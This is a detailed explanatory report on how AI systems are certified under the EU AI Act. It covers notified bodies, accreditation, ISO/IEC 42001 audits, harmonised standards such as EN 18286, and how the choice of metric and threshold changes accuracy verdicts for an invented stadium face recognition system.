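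A body accredited under a relevant harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Article 31 requirements that the standard covers. Accreditation isn't compulsory, however. An applicant without it can submit other documents to prove its competence, and the authority must then use them to verify and monitor that competence.

The Dutch transport inspectorate (ILT) designates assessors of marine equipment, and its practice suggests what a notifying authority for AI might examine. According to ILT's *Notified bodies marine equipment*, the inspectorate checks the applicant's accreditation certificate and scope, insurance and organisation chart, along with the RvA's assessment report. If AI authorities work the same way, they will mostly read the accreditation body's conclusions rather than test an assessor's knowledge of AI themselves.

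The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The notification describes the assessor's activities, the assessment procedures and types of AI systems it covers, and the proof of its competence. The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the proof is an accreditation certificate, and two months otherwise. The assessor may start work only if nobody objects. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the notifying state and the assessor, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. Two weeks is not long to examine a foreign assessor's knowledge of machine learning, so the other states will presumably rely on the accreditation in most cases.

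Supervision continues after designation. If a notifying authority has good reason to think that a body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate and hear the body's views. If it confirms a failure, it restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can also investigate a body whose competence is in doubt and ask the member state to act. If the state does not, the Commission can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation itself.

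When a notified body loses its designation, the certificates it issued can remain valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the AI system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for the system. The authority can extend this period. Certificates that the body should never have issued get no such protection. Providers could find it hard to get another notified body to take responsibility if there are hardly any to choose from.

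### The codes in Annex XIV

The European Union added a list of codes to the Act in 2026 so that a designation shows which AI systems a body can assess. AIP codes refer to the product laws in Section A of Annex I, AIB codes to the three kinds of biometric systems, and AIH codes to the underlying technology. An AIH code can be combined with either of the others.

To assess the face recognition system in the stadium example, a notified body would need the code AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. Software that reads X-rays would come under AIP 0111, for medical devices, as well as AIH 0204, so a body that knows image recognition well would still have to show that it understands medical devices.

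The code for agentic AI is less precise. AIH 0401 is a catch-all for emerging technologies without their own code, including agentic AI. Agents are systems that plan and carry out several steps with limited human involvement, for example by searching databases and sending emails. Nannini and colleagues observe that most agents use a large language model. Generative systems and systems based on general-purpose models already have a code, AIH 0301, so it is unclear whether a body that assesses such an agent needs one code or both.

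A notifying authority also has little to check an applicant against. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Act does not define an agent, and the AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. An assessor competent in agents would therefore have to know when to refuse a certificate. The Commission can add, move or remove codes without a new law, so it could later add one for agents.

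### Existing notified bodies and the 2028 deadline

Many future AI assessors are already notified bodies under the product laws. To spare them a duplicate procedure, the 2026 amendments provide for a single application and a unified assessment for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law allows it. A body designated under several Section A laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and that designation is valid for all of them. Documents from earlier designations can also support the application.

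In the meantime, these bodies may assess AI in products if authorities have already checked certain Article 31 requirements as part of the bodies' existing notification. The requirements concern independence, conflicts of interest, professional competence and sufficient staff with AI expertise. But an older notification, for radio equipment for example, may contain no evidence about AI expertise. In that case, authorities will have to add a check or interpret the old evidence generously.

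Bodies that use this option must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, their power to assess AI lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end at about the same time. Read literally, the preamble would end this temporary power six months before manufacturers need it, because the rules for AI in these products do not apply until August 2028. Article 43 itself sets only a deadline for applying, so a body that applies in time may be able to continue while the authority considers its application. That reading makes more sense, but the article doesn't state it explicitly.

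Team-NB complained in May 2026 that legislators had made little use of the almost two years available for setting up designation procedures. It warned of bottlenecks and of differences between countries that could make the Act fail for medical devices. The final text kept the August 2028 date that Team-NB considered too early. In October 2025, it had warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*.

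### How many notified bodies are there?

The number of bodies designated under the AI Act so far is uncertain. *Article 35* of the Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of these bodies, with each one's identification number and activities. A provider should ask for an entry in that list as proof of designation. Some online guides mention a small number of designations by early 2026, but they give no figure from the list to support this.

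The case of DEKRA, a large testing and certification company, shows how easily the two approvals can be confused. In March 2026, DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* announced that the RvA had accredited the company for all three types of biometric systems in the Act. It described DEKRA as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" but mentioned no designation. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* then called the company the first "officially authorized" organisation for this work.

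In June 2026 the Netherlands had only draft legislation to appoint its notifying authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. A Dutch applicant could therefore be accredited but have no national authority that could designate it under the Act. Only nine member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by then, twelve had partial arrangements or proposals, and six had designated neither. These figures and Team-NB's expectation that designation procedures would start in early 2027 suggest that there were few notified bodies, if any, in mid-2026.

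### Three national arrangements

Member states had to appoint their authorities by August 2025. Pinto found that, a week before the deadline, 21 of them had not submitted an implementing law. Pinto attributes the delays to disputes over who should get which powers, slow legislatures and political events such as Germany's early election.

The arrangements differ in how many separate checks an assessor faces. Hungary made its existing accreditation authority the notifying authority. This keeps the expertise in one place, but a single organisation can decide both whether an assessor is competent and whether to designate it.

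Germany's draft law would make the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, both notifying authority and market surveillance authority, while accreditation stays with a separate body. The Bundesnetzagentur says existing notifying authorities for products such as medical devices will also take on the corresponding AI tasks, unless lawmakers decide otherwise. An authority that both designates assessors and monitors the market would quickly learn if certified products were defective, but it might hesitate to blame an assessor it had designated itself.

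The Dutch draft would give both roles to ten sectoral authorities, including the data protection authority and the central bank. Each would know its sector well, but all ten would need staff who can judge AI assessors, and they might apply Article 31 differently.

### What can accreditation verify if experts are scarce?

An accreditation body can check many things without knowing more about AI than the certifier does. It can check whether the certifier's auditors have the required qualifications, whether they record how they chose their samples, and whether someone else reviews their conclusions. It is harder to tell whether an auditor failed to run a test that would have revealed a serious fault, because that requires knowing which test should have been run.

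Accreditation bodies can employ specialists or bring in outside experts. The German body, for example, employs an AI expert, Mattis Jacobs, lead author of the article on assessment procedures. But outside experts may also work for certifiers, AI providers or consultancies, so the people best able to judge an auditor probably have conflicts of interest more often than others.

Money also limits how quickly accreditation bodies can build expertise, because somebody has to pay for developing a new scope. In its *Call for interest*, the RvA asks whether any organisation wants accreditation to assess machinery safety components that use self-evolving machine learning, to which the new machinery law will apply from January 2027. If few certifiers respond, the RvA has little reason to develop the scope, and its staff will gain little experience in the field.

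The Commission plans guidelines on the competences and designation of assessors, according to its amendment proposal on IPEX, the document exchange of the EU's parliaments. These could help authorities ask better questions, but they would not show whether an assessor finds faults. Laboratories have a more direct check, proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same sample and an organiser compares the results. Article 31 does not require such a test for AI certifiers, but one could work if an organiser gave several certifiers the same system with known faults and counted how many each found.

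## What does a voluntary AI certificate attest?

No provider needs a certificate under Annex VII of the AI Act before December 2027, so the AI certificates that companies advertise today are mostly voluntary. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Any company that develops, provides or uses AI can apply. The certificate attests that an auditor found that the company governs its AI as the standard requires, within a scope the company proposed.

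### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The company must adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities. It must assess the risks of its AI and, in a separate impact assessment, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It then selects controls to address what it found. Annex A of the standard lists possible controls, for example on data. The company records which controls it applies, and why it left others out, in a "statement of applicability". It must also audit itself regularly, and its top managers must review how well the management system is working.

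A firm can get a voluntary AI certificate without meeting a set error rate or fairness threshold. For example, a firm whose software ranks job applicants could set itself the objective of investigating every complaint about an unfair ranking within thirty days, and the auditor would check whether it does. A competitor could set a limit on the difference between the rates at which its software recommends men and women. Both could get the same certificate, although the competitor has promised applicants much more.

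NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian accreditation body for certifiers, limits what the firm can leave out of the certificate's scope. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the firm has identified the controls required by its risk assessment. So the firm could probably get its ranking software certified without including a chatbot it also sells, but it could not leave out the team that chooses the ranking software's training data.

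The checklist also contains a note that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditor assesses whether the firm's procedures can keep it within the law, but does not determine whether a particular ranking broke discrimination law.

### The audit, from the documents to the renewal

Before the audit, the certifier asks the firm which material it cannot share, such as source code or raw data. The audit goes ahead if the certifier thinks it can audit the management system adequately without this material. A certificate therefore does not prove that an auditor has seen the code or the data.

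In stage 1, the auditors mainly read documents, including the policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the records of internal audits, to judge whether the firm is ready for the main audit. This visit usually lasts two days, according to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's note for its clients. The auditors also tell the firm which problems could count against it later, and the firm gets time to fix them.

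In stage 2, the auditors interview staff, watch processes and examine records, partly to confirm that the firm "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". LRQA also mentions functional testing of controls, which seems to mean checking, for instance, that a complaint reaches the person who is supposed to handle it, rather than testing the ranking model. The firm agrees the dates in advance and may object to an auditor. Short-notice audits are possible later, for example after a complaint.

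Auditors check only samples, and they must say so in their report. Suppose the firm has 200 records of changes to its model, and ten lack a required approval. An auditor who draws ten records at random has about a 59% chance of finding nothing wrong. Auditors can make finding a problem more likely by choosing the riskiest changes, but LRQA warns clients that an audit without findings does not mean there are no problems.

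LRQA calls a nonconformity major if part of the management system is missing or has not been put into practice, or if the evidence raises significant doubt that the firm can achieve its own policy or comply with regulations. A firm that had never done an internal audit would get a major nonconformity. A minor one is a weakness that has not yet done much damage, such as a few outdated risk assessments. Under LRQA's definition, biased rankings could be a major nonconformity if they cast serious doubt on the firm's ability to comply with discrimination law, but they would not automatically count as major or minor. The auditors are not allowed to suggest a solution, because that would be consultancy.

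People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. They need proof that the company has corrected any major nonconformities, but only a credible plan for correcting minor ones, so a newly certified company may still have known weaknesses. If the certifier cannot verify within six months of stage 2 that a major nonconformity has been corrected, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

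The certifier audits the firm at least once each calendar year, with the first audit due within twelve months of the certification decision. LRQA normally audits every six months. These surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system, but they always include complaints, internal audits, changes and how the firm advertises its certificate. A positive conclusion from the lead auditor is enough to keep the certificate in force, without a new independent decision. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the firm persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the audits. The certificate expires after three years, and the certifier carries out a full reassessment before then.

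Between visits, the firm must report without delay anything that could affect its management system. The examples in NABCB's checklist are organisational, such as new owners, the replacement of key technical staff or major changes to processes, and do not include a new model version. The firm could presumably replace its ranking model the week after an audit without telling the certifier, as long as it followed its own replacement procedure.

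### Who audits, and for how long

ISO/IEC (2025) added requirements for certifiers in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, plus at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and must have completed at least ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years.

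One year of AI-related work is little experience for judging whether a company has overlooked a risk. The standard partly compensates for this by setting requirements for the team as a whole. Together, its members must know machine learning methods, impact assessment and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

Lead auditors are supposed to learn from someone who has already done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. There can't have been many such people at first, since BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management systems as a "new certification market". Until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, three audits of information security management can therefore replace the three AI audits. A team that issues an AI certificate today may have a leader whose experience is mostly in information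 security.

Audit time depends mainly on headcount. In the final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC (2025) started from the number of people involved in AI life cycle processes and then listed factors for adjusting the result. The audit firm Sensiba, in Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, gives these starting figures, in auditor days, and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006:

| People working with AI | AI producer (responsible for the full life cycle) | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
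|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

An auditor day is one auditor working for one day, so the five auditor days for a producer with ten people would take two auditors two and a half days. At a producer with 175 people, the auditors have less than a tenth of an auditor day per person. The number of people the AI affects does not change the starting figure, so a team of ten whose software screens a million applicants starts with the same five days as a team of ten whose software sorts holiday photographs. The certifier has to consider risk and complexity when it sets the final time, which should give the first team a longer audit, but five days is still a short time to test a model thoroughly.

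### Reading a certificate

A certificate contains more than its logo, and most of what a buyer needs is in these entries:

| Entry | What to check |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Who issued it, and whether the issuer confirms that it is still valid |
| Accreditation mark | Which accreditation body, and whether the issuer's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Legal entity and sites | Whether this is the company that will sign the contract |
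| Activities, products and services | Whether the service in question is on the list |
| Statement of applicability | Which version the auditors used, and whether the company will share it |
| Dates | When the certificate took effect and when it expires |

For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2024 that it had an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later it reported that its first surveillance audit had ended with no findings.

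The list of services is the most informative part of the certificate. It omits Rekognition, the AWS service that analyses faces and other images, so a police force considering Rekognition could not have relied on that certificate. A certificate for cloud services also doesn't cover the AI in Amazon's online shop. Bedrock gives customers access to models from other companies, but the certificate concerns how AWS manages the service, and an auditor of AWS would not normally have examined how another company trained its model.

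A customer should check the certificate itself for the issuer, the accreditation mark and the legal entity. The issuer must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is. Any service not listed is outside the scope, but the controls that a company chose not to apply appear only in its statement of applicability. The certificate gives only that document's version, and the certifier must keep the contents confidential unless the company publishes them. "No findings" means that the auditors recorded no problems in what they sampled.

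Companies often claim more than their certificates attest. Integral Ad Science (IAS), which measures online advertising, extended its certificate to the AI in its tools for measuring attention and detecting ad fraud. According to its press release in MarTech Series, the certificate demonstrates that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". The certificate supports the claim that IAS manages its AI in a structured way, but not the claim that its use of AI is safe, which is about results. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Certifiers must act against misleading references to their certificates, so the certifier initially decides whether an advertisement is misleading.

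### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

A certifier can issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without being accredited, since the standard is voluntary. No accreditation body has watched an unaccredited certifier's auditors, checked their qualifications or made sure that the certifier does not also advise the companies it certifies. The certifier may do careful work and promise to follow ISO/IEC 42006, but the customer has only its word for this.

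Accredited and unaccredited certificates can look alike. A certifier may also be accredited for a standard in another field, such as information security, but not for AI management systems. The accreditation body's register shows which standards a certifier's accreditation covers.

Calling certification "accreditation" adds to the confusion. Accreditation is for certifiers, but Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* refers to the "ISO 42001 accreditation" of Corsight, a face recognition company that has a certificate.

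### Schemes that assess the product

Corsight also had its product evaluated by BSI, the British national standards body, which also works as a certifier. This is a different service from ISO/IEC 42001 certification. BSI examined Corsight's software with controlled datasets, checked it for bias, tested how well it coped with degraded data, and reviewed how the company governs it over its life cycle. Biometric Update reported that BSI had independently verified the company's performance claims. That is stronger evidence about the software than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its value depends on what the company claimed, because verifying a claimed error rate of, say, 5% confirms the figure without showing that it is low enough.

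In October 2026 BSI launched new assurance schemes, which Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, links to growing demand for independent testing. They have three subjects:

- High-risk biometrics. According to BSI, it also has an accreditation to assess all three kinds of biometric system on the AI Act's list.
- The performance of large language models. The object here is how well a model does its task. A model that summarises contracts accurately could pass and still reveal confidential data, unless the test includes that.
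- Product risk management. This is closer to a management system audit, but it concerns how a company handles the risks of a product and not how it governs AI in general.

For any of these, a buyer needs to know the version tested, the data used and the pass mark. Without this information, a product trust mark is not much easier to interpret than a management system certificate.

A small experiment illustrates what a product assessment can find. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess an emotion recognition model from an art installation in which the film changes with the viewer's facial expression. At first, they could not properly judge the model's fairness because the datasets had too little information on race, age and other characteristics. They switched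 to adapted datasets, improved the model and assessed it again. It was now more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. Technical tests during the process also exposed inconsistent performance and gaps in the documentation.

An auditor of the management system would have asked whether the developers had a procedure for checking their data, and might well have accepted the procedure without noticing that the data were insufficient. But the experiment is weak evidence for product certification by outsiders, because Autischer and colleagues improved and assessed the same model themselves. They also covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, partly because they ran out of time.

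ISO/IEC allows a product certification scheme to use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the product certifier can avoid repeating the same checks and concentrate on the system itself.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

Among standards, only harmonised ones give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it assesses each standard it has requested before publishing the reference. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that came from outside this procedure and appeared before the Act's text was final. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 matched the Act only in part.

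The mismatch goes beyond procedure. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system:

| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls the company can select |
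| Procedures for managing data | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring of the product after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

BSI sells both standards, so it has some interest in showing that companies need the second. But the gaps follow from the purpose of ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company select its own controls and exclude any it decides do not apply. A provider of a high-risk system can't exclude its duty to report serious incidents in this way.

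The European standard EN 18286, formerly the draft prEN 18286, fills these gaps. European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. It did not yet have legal effect, although BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised a presumption of conformity on 23 July. The Commission's decision to publish the standard's reference took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

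A provider that follows EN 18286 can now rely on the presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. It doesn't need a certificate, because the presumption depends only on meeting the standard. A voluntary certificate may still help the provider convince customers or a market surveillance authority that it meets the standard.

Following EN 18286 does not show whether the AI system itself meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* refers to Articles 9 to 15 for these requirements, which need their own harmonised standards. The firm with the stadium face recognition system could therefore have a quality management system that fully follows EN 18286, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and still have to go to a notified body because it had applied only part of the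 standard for the AI system itself.

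## Who decides what the requirements mean and what counts as evidence?

The firm with the stadium face recognition system must also comply with Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". The Act doesn't specify a number or which errors matter most. A system can be good at recognising banned people and still wrongly flag many other spectators to stewards. Somebody has to settle these points before a notified body can issue a certificate, and most of the people who do so hold no public office.

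### From "appropriate" to a verdict

Lawmakers made the first choice by writing an adjective instead of a figure. They left the figures to the provider, whose instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 9, the provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, but risk management is the provider's duty, so the provider judges first.

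Harmonised standards could set a maximum error rate, but a standard for AI in general is poorly suited to this, as Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the methods and separate "profiles" to set the thresholds for each sector. The draft standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, is a general one, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Unless someone writes a profile for face recognition at sports grounds, the firm will probably have to propose and justify its own limit.

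The firm does this in its technical documentation, where it also describes the system's intended purpose. The wording of that description matters because the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the purpose. If stewards compare every alert with the photograph before they approach anyone, the system can acceptably make more mistakes than one that locks a turnstile automatically.

The notified body turns the standard's clauses into a checklist and decides which records will satisfy each item. Suppose the standard requires the provider to justify its threshold. One certifier might accept a signed memo saying that 0.3% is usual in the industry, while another might want to see how many alerts the stewards can check properly before kick-off. Someone at the notified body then decides whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

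| Choice | Who usually makes it | In the stadium |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The firm, from the options in the standard | False alerts per spectator, or the share of alerts that are wrong |
| Threshold | The firm, unless a sector standard sets one | At most 0.3% |
| Test population | The firm, within the standard's rules on data | Equal groups, or a typical crowd |
| Sample size | The firm, though the notified body can demand more tests | 10,000 people per group |
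| Acceptable remaining risk | The firm first, then the notified body | How many innocent people stewards may stop at a match |
| Sufficient proof | The notified body | Whether a result just under the limit is enough |

Under internal control, the provider makes all the choices that the standards leave open, including the last one.

### One test, opposite verdicts

Suppose the firm sets a limit of 0.3% for false alerts and tests the system on four groups of 10,000 people, none of whom is banned. (All the figures are invented.)

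| Group | False alerts | Rate | Share of a typical crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| B | 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| C | 20 | 0.2% | 15% |
| D | 60 | 0.6% | 5% |

The system produced 100 false alerts in 40,000 tests, so the plain average is 0.25% and the system passes. If the limit applies to each group separately, it fails, because group D is at 0.6%, twice the limit. A third assessor might weight the rates by the make-up of the crowd:

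0.40 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 0.6% = 0.14%

Now the system passes easily, with less than half the permitted rate.

All three calculations are correct. The weighted rate predicts the stewards' workload, about 56 false alerts at a match with 40,000 spectators. The rate for group D is the risk to one of its members, who is six times as likely as someone in group A to trigger a false alert. The plain average is harder to defend because it assumes that all four groups are equally large, which is not true of the crowds at this stadium.

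Annex IV requires the firm to report accuracy for each group, so the notified body should at least see the 0.6%. But the Act doesn't explicitly require the firm to keep every group below the limit.

The choice of groups also matters. If the firm had recorded only the sex of those it tested, and half the false alerts had concerned women, it could have reported a rate of 0.25% for both men and women without anyone noticing group D.

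The choice of metric can affect the impression just as much. Suppose twenty banned people attend that match and the system recognises eighteen of them. With the 56 false alerts, that makes 74 alerts, of which about three in four are wrong. The firm could still truthfully advertise that 99.86% of ordinary spectators pass without a false alert. It could reduce the false alerts by requiring a closer facial match, but the system would then miss more of the banned people. Meeting a limit on false alerts is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the system is useful.

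A high error rate is easier to miss in a small sample. If the firm had tested only 500 people from group D, a system with a true false-alert rate of 0.6% for that group would have had about a one in five chance of producing no more than one false alert. The measured rate would then have been at most 0.2%, and the system would have passed for group D. To show with 95% confidence that a group's rate is below 0.3%, the firm would need to test about 1,000 people from that group and get no false alerts.

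Even the plain average of 0.25% might not be enough proof, since testing another 40,000 people would give a slightly different result. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the test. The upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is about 0.304%, just above the limit. A one-sided 95% bound, which covers only how high the rate might be, is about 0.295%, just below it. So a notified body that insists on a statistical margin could still reach either verdict, unless somebody has specified which margin to use.

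The Act's requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" raises a similar problem. A test sample of 1,000 spectators that mirrors the match-day crowd is representative of it, but includes only about 50 people from group D, far too few to estimate that group's rate. A sample with four equal groups would give a much better estimate for group D but would not mirror the crowd. The draft standard on data, prEN 18284, is to define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness (StandICT.eu, *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*), but someone will still have to decide whom the data should represent.

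The standard writers know that such phrases are hard to standardise. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport, who leads the working group on data, asked how to standardise "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled", and said help would be welcome. Both phrases come from the Act's original conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. The stadium firm might need such data to find out that group D exists.

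### The same choices in a real assessment

The self-assessment of an art installation's emotion recognition model, published in January 2026, shows how many of these choices come up even in a small project. The model sorts faces into angry, fearful, calm and surprised. Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the original version and found that it was right 53.9% of the time. Its confidence was only about 27%, while a model that rated all four emotions equally likely would be at 25%.

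They concluded that the documented accuracy hid a serious weakness, which an assessor who read only the documentation would have missed. The general point is sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The training method they describe for the original model does not reward realistic probabilities, so the low confidence may partly reflect how the model scaled its answers.

The improved model had over 300,000 adjustable parameters instead of about 1,700, and better training data. Its accuracy was 68.2% and its confidence was 78.7%. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability. If both figures describe the same images, a stricter assessor might have objected that the model was now more confident than its accuracy justified. The accuracy figures for the original and improved models are also not strictly comparable, because the team had added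 a third collection of photographs and halved the number of calm faces.

The improved model passed because the minimum accuracy was 60%. The paper doesn't explain where this minimum comes from, and at 70% the model would have failed.

For fairness, the team compared accuracy between groups:

| Group | Accuracy of the improved model |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| Caucasian | Nearly 70% |
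| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.6% |

The largest gap between the racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which Autischer and colleagues consider acceptable, though they give no threshold for an unacceptable gap. They took the race, sex and age labels from FairFace, a program that estimates them from a photograph. If FairFace makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, those mistakes affect the comparison.

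Accuracy for people over seventy was 45.6%, far below the 60% minimum that the team applied to the model as a whole. This is the same problem as with group D. The team set the result aside because it could not find more training data and because older people are not the installation's main audience, but it says that other uses would require a solution before certification. Accuracy on blurred images was also below 60%, at 54.9%, and the team accepted this because an exhibition can control its camera.

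These judgements are defensible for an art installation, and the team reports them openly. But they show how much a pass depends on the description of the intended use. The same model should fail if it were used in a care home, even though its accuracy would be the same.

Autischer and colleagues also chose to assess only reliability and fairness, leaving out other dimensions to which their preliminary analysis had assigned a medium risk. A reader who learns only that the model met the criteria wouldn't know this.

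### Who writes the European standards

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national standards bodies. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a Joint Technical Committee for AI, JTC 21, whose working groups draft the texts.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, as Bisconti and Galisai explain. If the accuracy standard says that providers *should* report the worst group's rate, a provider can ignore the advice and still follow the standard. Each harmonised standard also has an annex that links its clauses to articles of the law, and these links determine what the presumption of conformity covers.

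A finished draft goes to public enquiry. The national bodies have twelve weeks to vote and comment, according to Smith, and seventeen partner organisations can also comment. A formal vote and final approval follow. For the AI standards, the Commission added a check before the enquiry, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the committee's work on broader participation. The check can take months. The working group finished the risk management draft in December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), and the enquiry draft is dated May 2026.

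The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee's work. In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission cited a questionnaire within the committee that found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

That figure doesn't settle the matter, because it is not clear whom the questionnaire counted as independent. The category could include consultants with clients in the industry. The Commission holds no official statistics of its own, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them. A count of experts is also weak evidence of who writes the first draft or can afford to attend every meeting. The EU pays some groups to take part, with about €366,000 a year for ETUC and €1.37 million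 for the consumer organisation ANEC, but these grants cover standards of every kind.

The Commission rejects applying its own conflict-of-interest rules to the committee because they would exclude experts from companies that provide AI systems, and the committee needs their technical knowledge. The need for expertise is a fair point, but without those rules, some of the people who decide how to measure face recognition systems may work for companies that sell them.

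Commission officials attend the meetings but do not vote or draft. Seven were registered as observers at the time of the reply. Their influence comes mainly at the end, when the Commission decides whether to publish a standard's reference. The Commission usually has outside consultants review standards, but for AI it will use its own staff.

Under the reviewers' checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not interpret the law. These criteria are hard to reconcile for a word like "appropriate", because any rule precise enough to determine which of the three stadium calculations to use would also settle what the law means. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

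### Where the standards stand at the end of 2026

JTC 21 is running late. In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group works faster but leaves less room for participants with little time or money.

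By December 2026, most of the standards had missed that target:

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published; presumption of conformity since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
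| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Separate project since August 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | In preparation |

The dates for risk management, cybersecurity and logging come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and two iTeh Standards catalogue entries, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The cybersecurity draft is supposed to contain objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. A notified body would also want similar criteria for accuracy.

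Accuracy is one of the least advanced subjects. It used to share a draft with robustness. DIN, the German standards body, still lists that draft as "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary now describes a document about transparency (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). DIN says the separate accuracy project began on 4 August 2026. That leaves the committee sixteen months to finish the draft, hold the enquiry and the vote, and get the Commission's approval before the rules for biometric systems apply.

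The Luxembourg quality portal Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 in development. These totals overstate readiness for the Act, because the published standards include one on the competence of AI ethicists.

If the harmonised standard on accuracy is late, the stadium firm's notified body will have to decide what "appropriate" means without it, and a provider of hiring software will have to decide alone.

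### Common specifications

The Commission can issue common specifications when standards are missing or inadequate, and these give the same presumption of conformity. If it did so, officials would write the rule on false alerts themselves, or at least be responsible for it, instead of approving a private committee's text.

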